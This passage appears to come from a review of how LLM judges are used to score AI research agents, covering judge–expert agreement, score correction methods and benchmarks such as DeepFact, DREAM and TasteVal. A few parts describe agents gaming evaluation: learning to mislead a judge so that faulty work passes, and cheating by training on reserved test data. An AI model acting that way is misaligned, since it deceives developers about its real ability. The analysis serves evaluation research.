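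This isn't six independent confirmations of the scores, though, because the judges' overall scores correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92, and models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In Han and Kim's study, the two best judges, from Anthropic and Google, each agreed with the voters on 22 of 23 pairs of chat systems. Both got the same pair wrong, so requiring them to agree removed no errors.

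Models can agree with each other much more than people do. For *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a researcher and a professional annotation team labelled 90 items using only the abstracts of astronomy papers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.17, while two leading models from different companies reached 0.60. The labels don't show whether the models were also right more often.

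### From agreement to accuracy

Under strong assumptions, agreement rates do imply something about accuracy. Suppose that one report in each pair is truly better, that nobody calls a tie, and that graders make their mistakes independently. If every expert is right with probability p, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.684, so p = 0.80.

If the judge is right with probability q, it agrees with an expert when both are right or both are wrong:

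pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.713, so q = 0.85.

On these assumptions, the DeepResearch Bench figures imply that an expert picks the better report about 80% of the time and the judge about 85%. The judge would be the better grader, even though it disagrees with experts in more than a quarter of cases.

But Du and colleagues compared the judge with the average of three experts' scores, not with one expert at a time. A panel is usually more accurate than any of its members. If each expert is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. Substituting 0.90 for p in the second equation gives a q of 0.77, which makes the judge slightly worse than a single expert. So 71.3% being higher than 68.4% does not show that the judge is better.

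*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this kind of comparison can make a judge look better than it is. It used a large set of sentence pairs, and five people had labelled each pair by whether one sentence follows from the other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority label and Claude 3 Sonnet's label, so the model seemed as reliable as a person. On the most disputed pairs, alpha was 0.04 among the people and 0.37 between the majority label and the model's. On the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed, the model gave a different answer 11% of the time. The model was bound to do worse than the people on those pairs, since they were the ones without any human disagreement. But they were also the clearest cases, and the overall agreement figure hid the model's mistakes on them.

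When experts disagree, even a useless judge can look acceptable. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a coin toss will always agree with one of them. So when experts agree very little, a judge agreeing with them more than they agree with each other is only weak evidence that the judge is reliable. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge matched 68% of individual experts' verdicts on pairs of AI-written research reports, while the experts matched each other 58% of the time. The comparison used only ten pairs, so the judge's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

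*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) treats such a result more cautiously. Its two judges had average kappas of 0.59 and 0.55 with individual experts, compared with 0.48 between experts. The researchers had decided in advance not to call any judge adequate unless the experts agreed with each other closely enough. The experts' agreement was below that threshold, so the researchers gave no verdict on either judge.

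### When people and judges share a preference

The assumption that mistakes are independent is the hardest to defend. Suppose that graders ignore which report is better and tend to choose the more fluent one. If p is now the chance that an expert chooses the more fluent report, and q the chance that the judge does, the equations and their answers stay the same. Experts who choose the more fluent report 80% of the time agree with each other in 68.4% of cases, and a judge that chooses it 85% of the time agrees with an expert in 71.3%.

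How often they are right then depends on how often the more fluent report is also the better one.

| Pairs in which the more fluent report is better | Expert is right | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 85% |
| 70% | 62% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 36% |

Every row of the table produces the same agreement rates. In the third row, neither the experts nor the judge do better than chance, and in the fourth, the judge is the worse grader because it favors fluency more strongly than the experts do. More comparisons would measure the agreement more precisely but wouldn't show which row is true.

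Real experts are unlikely to ignore substance entirely. Those who graded for DeepResearch Bench spent about an hour and a half on the four reports for each question. But Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and models. A report with an impressive but invented reference list could therefore win over both the experts and the judge, and their agreement would count as evidence that the judge is reliable.

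Comparison with experts is much better at detecting biases that people do not share. The experts who preferred literature reviews by people to those by AI systems exposed the bias of a judge that ranked the human drafts near the bottom. Low agreement can be ambiguous too, because the people may be the ones who are wrong. Han and Kim found that three judges all contradicted the user's vote in 15.8% of the comparisons in which each judge chose a winner. The expected rate was 3.5% if the judges disagreed with users independently of one another. A single vote can't show whether the judges share a bias or the user picked an answer that most readers would consider worse.

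### Testing the experts

Experts' judgments are easier to test on factual claims than on overall preferences, but experts disagree about facts too. In *HERA* (2026), a study of an AI agent that measures quantum devices, two experts graded the agent's claims and gave exactly the same mark to 64.8% of the items that both considered checkable. The first expert considered 24 items impossible to verify and the second considered 51 impossible, but only eight items were in both groups.

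In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested experts on claims with known answers, much as *Time to REFLECT* tests judges on known faults instead of people's preferences. The experts were PhD students who had published in the relevant field. Each wrote research questions, received reports from three research agents and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. Their pay depended partly on passing a hidden test.

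That test consisted of 143 claims mixed in with the ordinary ones. The researchers had put an error in 120 of them, such as a conclusion that goes further than the evidence. The other 23 were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the 143 correctly, which means they made 56 mistakes. At most 23 of those mistakes could have been about sound claims, so the experts accepted at least 33 of the 120 false ones.

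Experts' 39% error rate on the test claims may not apply to ordinary reports, because five-sixths of the test claims were false, compared with 27% of the other claims in the benchmark. If the experts' only mistake was to accept false claims as true, these figures imply that they missed nearly half of the false claims. At that rate, they would label about 87% of ordinary claims correctly. But false claims are the ones a judge most needs to catch, and a judge that missed the same ones as the experts would still agree with them.

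Adding a second expert doesn't necessarily help. In a pilot study, annotators working even slightly outside their speciality often deferred to the first annotator or made the same superficial judgement, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Their alternative, Audit-then-Score, allows the labels to be corrected. An AI agent checks each claim and submits its evidence whenever its verdict differs from the current label. The expert compares that evidence with the existing justification and keeps or changes the label. The researchers score the agent only after this review. The first round of auditing gave the following results for the 143 test claims.

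| Expert at first | Agent | Expert after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The experts accepted 32 of the agent's 40 valid corrections and rejected 19 of its 23 mistaken ones. Accuracy rose to 80.4%. Two more rounds, with stronger agents, raised it to 85.3% and then 90.9%. The three rounds of auditing took about half as much expert time as the original labelling, because each round left fewer disputes. Some of the improvement may have come from the experts looking at the claims again. A round of rechecking without an agent could measure that effect.

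The audit corrected none of the 16 claims that the expert and the agent both got wrong, because a shared mistake produces no dispute. Stronger agents in later rounds exposed some of these, but errors that every agent shares with the expert would stay in the benchmark. The labels may also drift towards the agents' way of reasoning. The researchers' own checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, supplied the challenges in the last two rounds. It scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, against 69.1% for the best rival using the same model, and its part in shaping the labels could explain some of that lead. The researchers plan to have experts recheck the benchmark whenever updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts.

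Expert labels in older benchmarks also contain mistakes. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that experts had checked. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements, they judged many of the labels wrong and raised the agent's estimated accuracy to 94.7%. Because they reviewed only the disagreements, the estimate could not fall. To find claims that the agent and the label both got wrong, they would also need to check a sample of the cases where the two agreed.

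## How a judge's errors limit the final score

Even if developers had perfect expert labels, and so knew exactly how often a judge passes bad work and fails good work, those mistakes would still distort an agent's score. A short formula gives the size of the distortion.

### From true quality to score

Take a benchmark whose judge passes or fails each criterion. Let p be the agent's true pass rate, meaning the share of criteria its reports really meet. The judge passes a share h of the met criteria (its hit rate) and a share f of the unmet ones (its false-pass rate). On average, the agent's score is

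score = p × h + (1 − p) × f.

If h is 0.9 and f is 0.3, a perfect agent scores 0.90, because the judge wrongly fails one met criterion in ten. An agent whose reports meet no criteria scores 0.30. Every other agent scores between those two numbers, so the differences between agents shrink. Agents that meet 60% and 70% of the criteria score 0.66 and 0.72, which reduces a 10-point gap to 6 points.

The shrinking factor is h − f, the hit rate minus the false-pass rate, which is 0.6 here. Jain and colleagues found a hit rate of about 0.96 and a false-pass rate of about 0.75 for judges of programming feedback. At those rates, a 10-point gap would shrink to about 2 points.

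*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rates of 0.9 and 0.3 to show that the direction of the judge's bias depends on an agent's true pass rate. The judge overrates agents with a true pass rate below 75%, because false passes add more to their scores than false fails take away, and underrates agents above 75%.

This limit is the judge ceiling. Grading more tasks reduces the random variation in a score, but the score of an agent that truly passes 70% of tasks still settles at 72%.

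A judge's errors lower the maximum score more when a task counts as passed only if the work meets every requirement, as in *ARE-bench*, where tasks have about 16. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of met requirements, independently of one another, a perfect agent would pass 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, of its tasks. If the judge wrongly failed 10%, a perfect agent would pass only 19%.

### When the wrong agent comes first

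If h and f were the same for every agent, scores would be compressed but the ranking would still be right. However, the rates can depend on how an agent writes. In this invented example, the judge passes half of Agent A's unmet criteria because Agent A writes fluently.

| Agent | True pass rate | h | f | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74 |
| B | 70% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72 |

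Agent A wins although its work is worse. The order reverses as soon as its false-pass rate exceeds 0.45.

A larger benchmark makes the wrong ranking more likely. If the verdicts are independent, A comes out ahead about 60% of the time with 100 criteria per agent, 84% with 1,000 and more than 99.9% with 10,000. The usual margin of error also shrinks, so the developer becomes more confident in the wrong ranking.

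*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes an even starker reversal. It proves that when a judge marks yes-or-no questions by its own answers, and every model is right wherever the judge is, the judge always ranks the models in reverse order of accuracy. For example, suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, so its true score is 85. The judge gives it 95, because the two agree on the other 15 wrong answers. A better model gets the same 80 right plus 15 more, so its true score is 95. The judge marks those 15 wrong and gives it 85.

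Real models' errors overlap less neatly, but they still distort the ranking. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the questions in a multiple-choice test correctly, yet using its answers as the key scrambled the order of ten leading models. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, kept the order almost intact. The accuracy of a ranking therefore depends less on how many mistakes a judge makes than on whether they favour particular agents.

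A single agreement figure can't rule out such favouritism. If a judge's verdicts are right 85% of the time for every agent, its errors could raise one agent's score by 15 points and lower another's by 15. The judge would be certain to rank two agents correctly only if their true scores were more than 30 points apart. To guarantee the right order for agents 2 points apart, it would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

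### Correcting a score

If the developer knows h and f, rearranging the formula recovers the true pass rate:

p = (score − f) / (h − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for screening tests. It gives (0.74 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 60% for Agent A and (0.72 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 70% for Agent B, which correctly ranks Agent B above Agent A.

People have to mark a sample of the work to estimate h and f, and the correction magnifies the uncertainty in those estimates. Dividing by 0.6 makes every random error two-thirds larger, and dividing by 0.1 would make it ten times as large.

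An alternative, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average score and subtracts the average difference between the judge's scores and people's on the sample that both marked. If the judge's overall average is 72% but it scores 2 points higher than people on the sample, the estimate is 70%. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict people's poorly.

The table applies these methods to Agent B, assuming the judge marks 1,000 criteria and people mark 200. Its 95% margins of error are calculated from the variance formulas in the two papers.

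| Method | Average estimate | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 72% | ±2.8 |
| Human marks alone | 70% | ±6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 70% | ±9.4 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 70% | ±5.3 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise here than ignoring the judge. For Agent A, whose h and f are closer together, the correction's margin of error would be about 15 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found prediction-powered inference more precise than the correction.

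Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction improves on using human marks alone. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad work, it must be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to help, even with unlimited verdicts. At 90% accuracy, the correction helps only for agents with true pass rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on chat comparisons was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

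In tests on six chatbots, the correction removed most of the bias, but its confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. Unlike prediction-powered inference, it remains valid if the share of good work in the human-marked sample differs from that in the benchmark, as long as h and f are the same in both. A developer could therefore collect 100 met and 100 unmet criteria once and keep using them.

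### Why each agent needs its own error rates

Reusing that sample for another agent is risky. If the developer measured h and f on Agent B and applied them to both agents, A's corrected score would be (0.74 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 73%, and its false lead over B would grow from 2 points to more than 3.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error of this kind. Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions without seeing the answer key. The difference h − f was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3, so the judge could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones.

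| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | – |
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with one set of judge error rates made the error worse and produced a confidence interval that excluded the true value. With separate rates for each model, the interval no longer excluded the true value, but it was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference ranked the right model first but overstated its lead threefold.

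Checking that the rates look similar doesn't fully solve the problem. In mathematics, the judge's h − f did not differ clearly between the two models, but one set of rates still turned a true difference of 0.3 points into a confident lead of 8.9 points for the wrong model. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's rates with their uncertainty, and making a weaker claim when the rates are poor or differ between models.

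Researchers often can't measure a judge's error rates for every kind of case. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of reviews of scientific papers made similar points, then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts a measured rate for the judge's error rates. The human-checked sample had no pairs in which people wrote both reviews, so the researchers assumed that the same error rates held for those pairs, which they call "a plausible but untested assumption".

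Human marks can be wrong too, as DeepFact's hidden test of experts showed. When they are, the corrected score estimates the marks the humans would have given, including their mistakes.

### When the error rates are only roughly known

A small human-marked sample gives only rough estimates of h and f. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use such a sample to set limits on both rates, then search within those limits for the values of p, h and f that make all the observed marks most probable.

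For example, suppose people mark 60 of Agent B's criteria, and the judge passed 38 of the 42 they find met and 5 of the 18 they find unmet. The method's usual setting keeps h between about 0.83 and 0.94 and f between about 0.19 and 0.42. With the judge's overall score of 0.72, those limits allow any true pass rate from 58% to 83%. The method also takes into account the human marks, which favour values near 42/60, or 70%.

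The limits prevent a few unlucky marks from pushing h or f to an implausible value, but they introduce a small bias if they exclude the true rate. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Grouping items by the judge's confidence and estimating separate rates for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human marks were scarce. These tasks need much less judgement than grading a research report, so the limits for research could be wider and the gains smaller.

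Shen and colleagues also analyse what happens when developers fix the two rates, h and f, in advance. If the values are wrong, some bias remains however much data the developers collect. For an agent that meets most criteria, an error in h biases the score more than an equal error in f, because h applies to more of the criteria.

### Why a judge may save at most half the human marks

All these methods combine a few human marks with many cheap verdicts from an AI judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that the verdicts can replace at most half of the human marks when the judge's verdicts on an agent are right at least half the time, but no more often than the agent's own work is. This limit holds for any unbiased method, even with unlimited verdicts, so a developer who needed 200 human marks without a judge would still need at least 100 with one.

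The proof starts from the variance of a single human mark, which is p(1 − p) for an agent with true pass rate p. This variance makes an average of human marks uncertain. A judge's verdict reduces it by changing the probability that the work is good. If that probability is t after the verdict, the remaining variance is t(1 − t). With unlimited verdicts, the part of the variance they can predict adds no uncertainty, so people need to measure only the rest. If half the variance remains, each human mark is as informative as two without the judge.

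To see how much must remain, imagine passing each piece of work at random with probability t. A wrong guess means passing bad work or failing good work, which happens with probability t(1 − t) + (1 − t)t = 2t(1 − t). The remaining variance is therefore half this guesser's error rate. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge is no more accurate than the agent, the guesser's average error rate is at least the agent's failure rate, 1 − p. At least (1 − p)/2 of variance therefore remains, and as a share of the original it is

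[(1 − p)/2] / [p(1 − p)] = 1/(2p).

Since p is at most 1, at least half the variance always remains. A human mark can be worth at most 2p marks, so the limit is tighter for any agent with p below 1. For an agent that passes 90% of the time, a human mark is worth at most 1.8 marks.

In the experiments, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting judges give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain, but raised it above two in only one more case, and only slightly. The judge was again the stronger model in that case.

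The theorem doesn't apply to Agent B, because the judge's verdicts on B are right 84% of the time, while B meets only 70% of the criteria. A looser limit applies in such cases. If the judge makes e times as many mistakes as the agent, each human mark can be worth up to 2/e. The judge makes 16 mistakes per 100 criteria and B makes 30, so e is 0.53 and the limit is 3.75. With unlimited verdicts, each human mark would actually be worth only 1.6.

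Hard research benchmarks may often be like this, because when agents fail half of their tasks, a moderately good judge is right more often than they are. The theorem applies as agents approach perfect scores. At that point, the differences between agents also become small and developers need the most human marks.

The theorem also assumes that developers choose the human-marked sample at random and don't already know h and f. Dorner and colleagues tried splitting questions by subject, which could in principle avoid the limit, but gains above a factor of two remained rare. Knowing h and f would remove the limit, which exists because people have to measure the judge's errors afresh for each new agent. If h and f were known, each verdict on Agent B would be worth 0.375 of a human mark by Shen and colleagues' formula, so 1,000 verdicts would add the equivalent of 375 marks and 10,000 would add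 3,750.

### Whether a judge must be able to do the research

The limit is looser when checking work is easier than doing it, as is often the case in research. An agent may need 20 searches to find a source, while a judge can check the citation by reading one page. A judge may also have information the agent lacked, such as a reference answer or an expert's list of criteria.

Some checks, such as deciding whether a report draws the right conclusion, require a judge to redo most of the original research. Detecting that the report omits an important study requires prior knowledge of that study or a search for it.

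*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 11 models answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and writing with how well they judged other models' answers to the same questions. Models that answered more questions correctly were generally better judges. On individual questions, however, answering correctly was only weakly related to judging correctly. After accounting for whether the judged answer was right, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and question set, and never above 0.5.

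One reason is that the judges tended to accept whatever they read. On the general-knowledge questions, the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points too high. This bias makes a judge accurate on right answers and inaccurate on wrong ones, regardless of its knowledge of the subject.

When the researchers gave each judge its own answer as a reference, the correlation rose by an average of 0.35. This brings the judge's knowledge into the grading, but also its mistakes. On the general-knowledge questions, the method beat ordinary judging only for models that could answer more than half correctly. The questions were short and the models are now old, so the result is better evidence that the two abilities can differ than of how much they differ in research.

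A judge's limits are clearest when it grades answers better than its own. In *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (2026), models sorted emails into categories, and each judge was a copy of the model under test. The judges preferred their own answers to those of a stronger model, and two of the three reversed their verdicts when the same two answers swapped places. The study concludes that such a judge can't recognize answers better than its own. This may apply less to research, because checking how an email was sorted is almost the same task as sorting it, whereas a judge of research may have sources, logs and code to help it.

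Agents can also make their work easier to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work that trained a model to write solutions a smaller model could verify. For a research agent, this could mean quoting the passage behind each claim so the judge doesn't have to find it.

### Choosing the best-scoring work

Choosing a winner creates a further error, even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose a developer runs an agent ten times on one question and keeps the report with the highest score. Each score is the report's true quality plus the judge's error. The winning report is probably better than average, but its score is probably also too high.

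If quality and error vary equally, independently and according to the normal distribution, half of the winner's apparent lead is real on average. The developer sees only their sum, and nothing in it indicates which of the two contributed more, so the best estimate is that each contributed half. More generally,

real share of the lead = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

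The table assumes that quality and error each have a standard deviation of 5 points. Leads are over the average report.

| Reports to choose from | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead | Real lead with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 12.5 |

Choosing from 100 reports instead of 10 still helps, but it increases the winner's real lead by 3.4 points and its apparent lead by 6.9. The developer can also expect the winner to score lower if an independent judge marks it again.

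A judge that does well across a whole benchmark can be much worse at picking the best of several reports by one agent on the same question. Reports on different questions may vary a lot in quality, with a standard deviation of, say, 10 points. If the judge's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, then on average 100/125, or 80%, of a report's lead in score reflects better quality. Ten reports by one agent on one question are more alike. If their quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, only 9/34, or 26%, of a lead reflects better quality, even though the judge's error is the same. This is one possible cause of the mismatch described in the title of *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026). It may also have contributed to the low accuracy of REFLECT's judges when they had to pick the sound version from a group.

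Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median verdict of three language models never clearly beat the best single judge. When the models used medium or high reasoning effort, their median gave the same wrong answer on all 84 criteria where another, cheaper judge was confidently wrong. A report that won because of such a mistake would probably win again with a different judge.

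### Training on a judge's scores

Training selects repeatedly rather than occasionally. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour behind the highest-scoring attempts more likely. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists rewards for reinforcement learning and filtering of training text among the uses of judges' verdicts. Methods for training research agents include *ArenaFlow*, which uses a pairwise judge, and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*.

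Training can raise the score by increasing p, which means better research, or by increasing f, which means the judge misses more faults. With h at 0.9 and f at 0.3, raising p by one percentage point adds 0.6 points to the score, while the same increase in f adds 1 − p points. For an agent that meets 30% of the criteria, that is 0.7 points, so misleading the judge raises the score slightly more than improving the research does. For an agent that meets 80%, it is only 0.2 points. The danger is therefore greatest on hard tasks, where an agent's work has many faults that the judge could miss.

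If training raised the weak agent's false-pass rate from 0.3 to 0.5 without improving its research, its score would rise from 0.48 to 0.62. Correcting the new score with the error rates from before training would give (0.62 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 53%, an apparent gain of 23 points, even though the agent still meets only 30% of the criteria.

A judge's feedback could also do harm when it isn't used for training. A judge without access to a source may wrongly flag an accurate sentence, and a model that revises its report in response may remove that sentence.

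A rising score from the judge used in training is weak evidence that an agent has become a better researcher. Using a different judge for the final test helps only partly, because the new judge may miss the same faults. A stronger test would have people grade samples of the agent's work from before and after training, without knowing which is which. If the judge's score rose but the human grades did not, the agent would have learned to satisfy the judge.

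## Scoring that depends less on a model's opinion

A statistical correction based on a few human marks can fix an average score, but it leaves each individual verdict as unreliable as before. Other researchers have tried four ways to give the verdict a better basis: letting the judge search for evidence, measuring what an agent's choices achieve, asking the people who know the research question best, and changing what the agent has to submit.

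### Judges that search for themselves

RACE's judge only compares two reports, and FACT's only compares a claim with the page it cites. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *DREAM* that such graders give high scores to fluent reports with accurate citations even if the facts are out of date or the argument is circular, a problem they call the "Mirage of Synthesis". To address it, they give the evaluator the same kind of tools as the research agent.

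In DREAM, an agent starts with only the question, searches the web, research papers and code repositories, then writes two sets of criteria. The first is a list of yes-or-no questions about facts that a current report should contain. The second is a list of questions about the report's reasoning, each with a plan for what to extract from the report, what evidence to look up and how to compare them. For the report on school start times, a plan might be to find out how much later each school opened, then check whether the report's explanation of the conflicting results fits those times.

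The evaluator reads the report only after that. To check facts, it extracts claims, writes a neutral search query for each and compares the claim with the search results, whether or not the report cited anything. The table shows who makes the main decisions.

| Mark | Who sets the criteria | Who applies them |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of key facts | Agent with search | Model without tools |
| Reasoning | Agent with search | Agent with search |
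| Factual accuracy | Fixed procedure | Model, using search results |
| Citations | Fixed procedure | Model, using the cited pages |
| Writing | Fixed rubric | Model without tools |

A model applies the criteria in every row. DREAM has the judge rely on evidence instead of its memory, but a model still decides which facts are essential, which search results to believe and whether an argument holds.

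The evidence does affect the scores. Ben Avraham and colleagues took 20 questions with fast-changing answers, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States, and produced three reports on each. One used information up to December 2025, and the others imitated reports from January 2025 and January 2024. DREAM's coverage score fell from 79 for the current reports to 45 for the January 2025 reports and 22 for the January 2024 reports. RACE's comprehensiveness score was 50.0 for both the current and the January 2025 reports. One of RACE's criteria was whether the report gave TikTok's deadline for a sale, so an old report could meet it with an old deadline, whereas DREAM's criterion specified the current date.

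A second test compared two reports on each of ten questions, one sound and one with planted flaws such as circular arguments. The flaws lowered DREAM's reasoning score by an average of 40% and RACE's score by 9%, and RACE sometimes scored the flawed report higher. Part of the gap arises because RACE's ratio shrinks differences. If the sound reports earned the same marks as the reference, a 9% fall would take RACE's score from 50% to 45.5%. The underlying marks would then have fallen by about 17%, which is still less than half of DREAM's 40% drop.

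The third test paired 15 true claims with 15 false ones and gave every claim a citation that supported it. As the researchers swapped in more false claims, FACT's score stayed the same, while DREAM's factual score fell roughly in line with the error rate.

These tests are small, and they measure how far a score falls when a report gets worse, not how often DREAM marks down a sound report because its own search went wrong. The researchers also replaced the model that applies the criteria, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two others, and the ranking of agents barely changed. But they compared only three agents, so this is weak evidence.

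Searching also makes grading slower and more expensive, since the evaluator has to investigate every question and then check every report. The criteria go out of date too, and a developer who rewrites them each month can't directly compare an agent's scores from different months. DREAM also grades only the finished report, not the agent's search.

### Measuring what an agent's choices achieve

If a research task has a number to improve, software can measure the improvement without a judge. But in an ordinary test of this kind, an agent may score badly either because it chose poor experiments or because it wrote faulty code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the choice of experiments from the coding by having one fixed agent do all the coding.

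The model under test acts as the Researcher and describes an experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results without suggesting what to do next. The Researcher then chooses another experiment. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or 120 hours have passed.

The eight tasks are secret so that no model can learn the answers in advance. In an example task that is not one of the eight, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. Software trains a small model on the selection and measures how well that model predicts text it was not trained on. The Researcher sees scores on one set of texts, but the final score comes from a second, hidden set.

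Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who gave instructions to the same Coder under the same limits. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline. The main score is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time,

where both times are how long it took to reach the final score of whichever did worse. Suppose the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model reached after 20. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model did worse, and the expert needed only 10 hours to match its final score, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

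| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final result relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |

The last column measures improvement over a deliberately simple solution. Opus 5.5 therefore reached the experts' results in less than half the computing time, but its final improvement over the simple solution was only 14% larger than theirs. The intervals are wide because the multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. The figure for the newest models is also indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared them with Claude Opus 5.0, then converted the result into expert units using models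 they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts.

Models still enforce the rules. One screens each experiment description, another screens the Coder's reports, and an auditor model checks for cheating after the run, such as training on data reserved for testing. People confirmed every case the auditor flagged, but a result that relied on cheating it missed would still count. These models can affect which results are valid, but they don't score the valid results.

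Avoiding a judge this way takes a lot of time and money at the start. Each task took about 30 hours to design and build, and an expert's attempt cost an average of $9,123, or about $219,000 for all 24. A run by Opus 5.5 costs $282.

The multiplier is also a poor measure of rigour. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, yet its estimated multiplier was well above the experts'. The hidden test set protects the benchmark from lucky results, but most research has no such protection, so an agent that rarely repeats its experiments could publish chance findings.

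Most research also lacks a clear number to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts used for comparison had known the scoring method. Grading originality still relied on a model's opinion. Claude Fable 5.0 searched the literature and classified 540 of the models' final submissions. It found no wholly new component in any of them, but it found none in the experts' submissions either.

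### What a checked proof leaves out

Research results can be measured with the most certainty in mathematics. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. The permanent is the sum of all the products that can be formed by taking one number from each row and column. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. The determinant can be calculated quickly, but the theorem implies that the permanent cannot, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

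Both companies also released versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from what came before. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the right theorem, but then they don't need to trust the company, the model or a judge to know that the proof is correct.

But Lean checks only the proof, not the research behind it. Suppose one agent works out why the permanent is hard to calculate, tests the idea on small grids and builds a proof around it. Another submits thousands of variations until Lean accepts one, and takes its central idea from an earlier paper without citing it. If both submit the same proof, they get the same result. To learn which agent was the better researcher, a developer would have to read their traces. Lean also can't help with the question of school start times, because the answer depends on evidence about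 the world.

### Who can judge the choice of question?

TasteVal and Lean both start with a problem that someone else chose. Tests of whether a model can pick a good problem have so far relied on opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows models pairs of AI safety research proposals and scores each model by how often it prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly after discussing their disagreements. Even on these pairs, another experienced researcher's estimated accuracy is only 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

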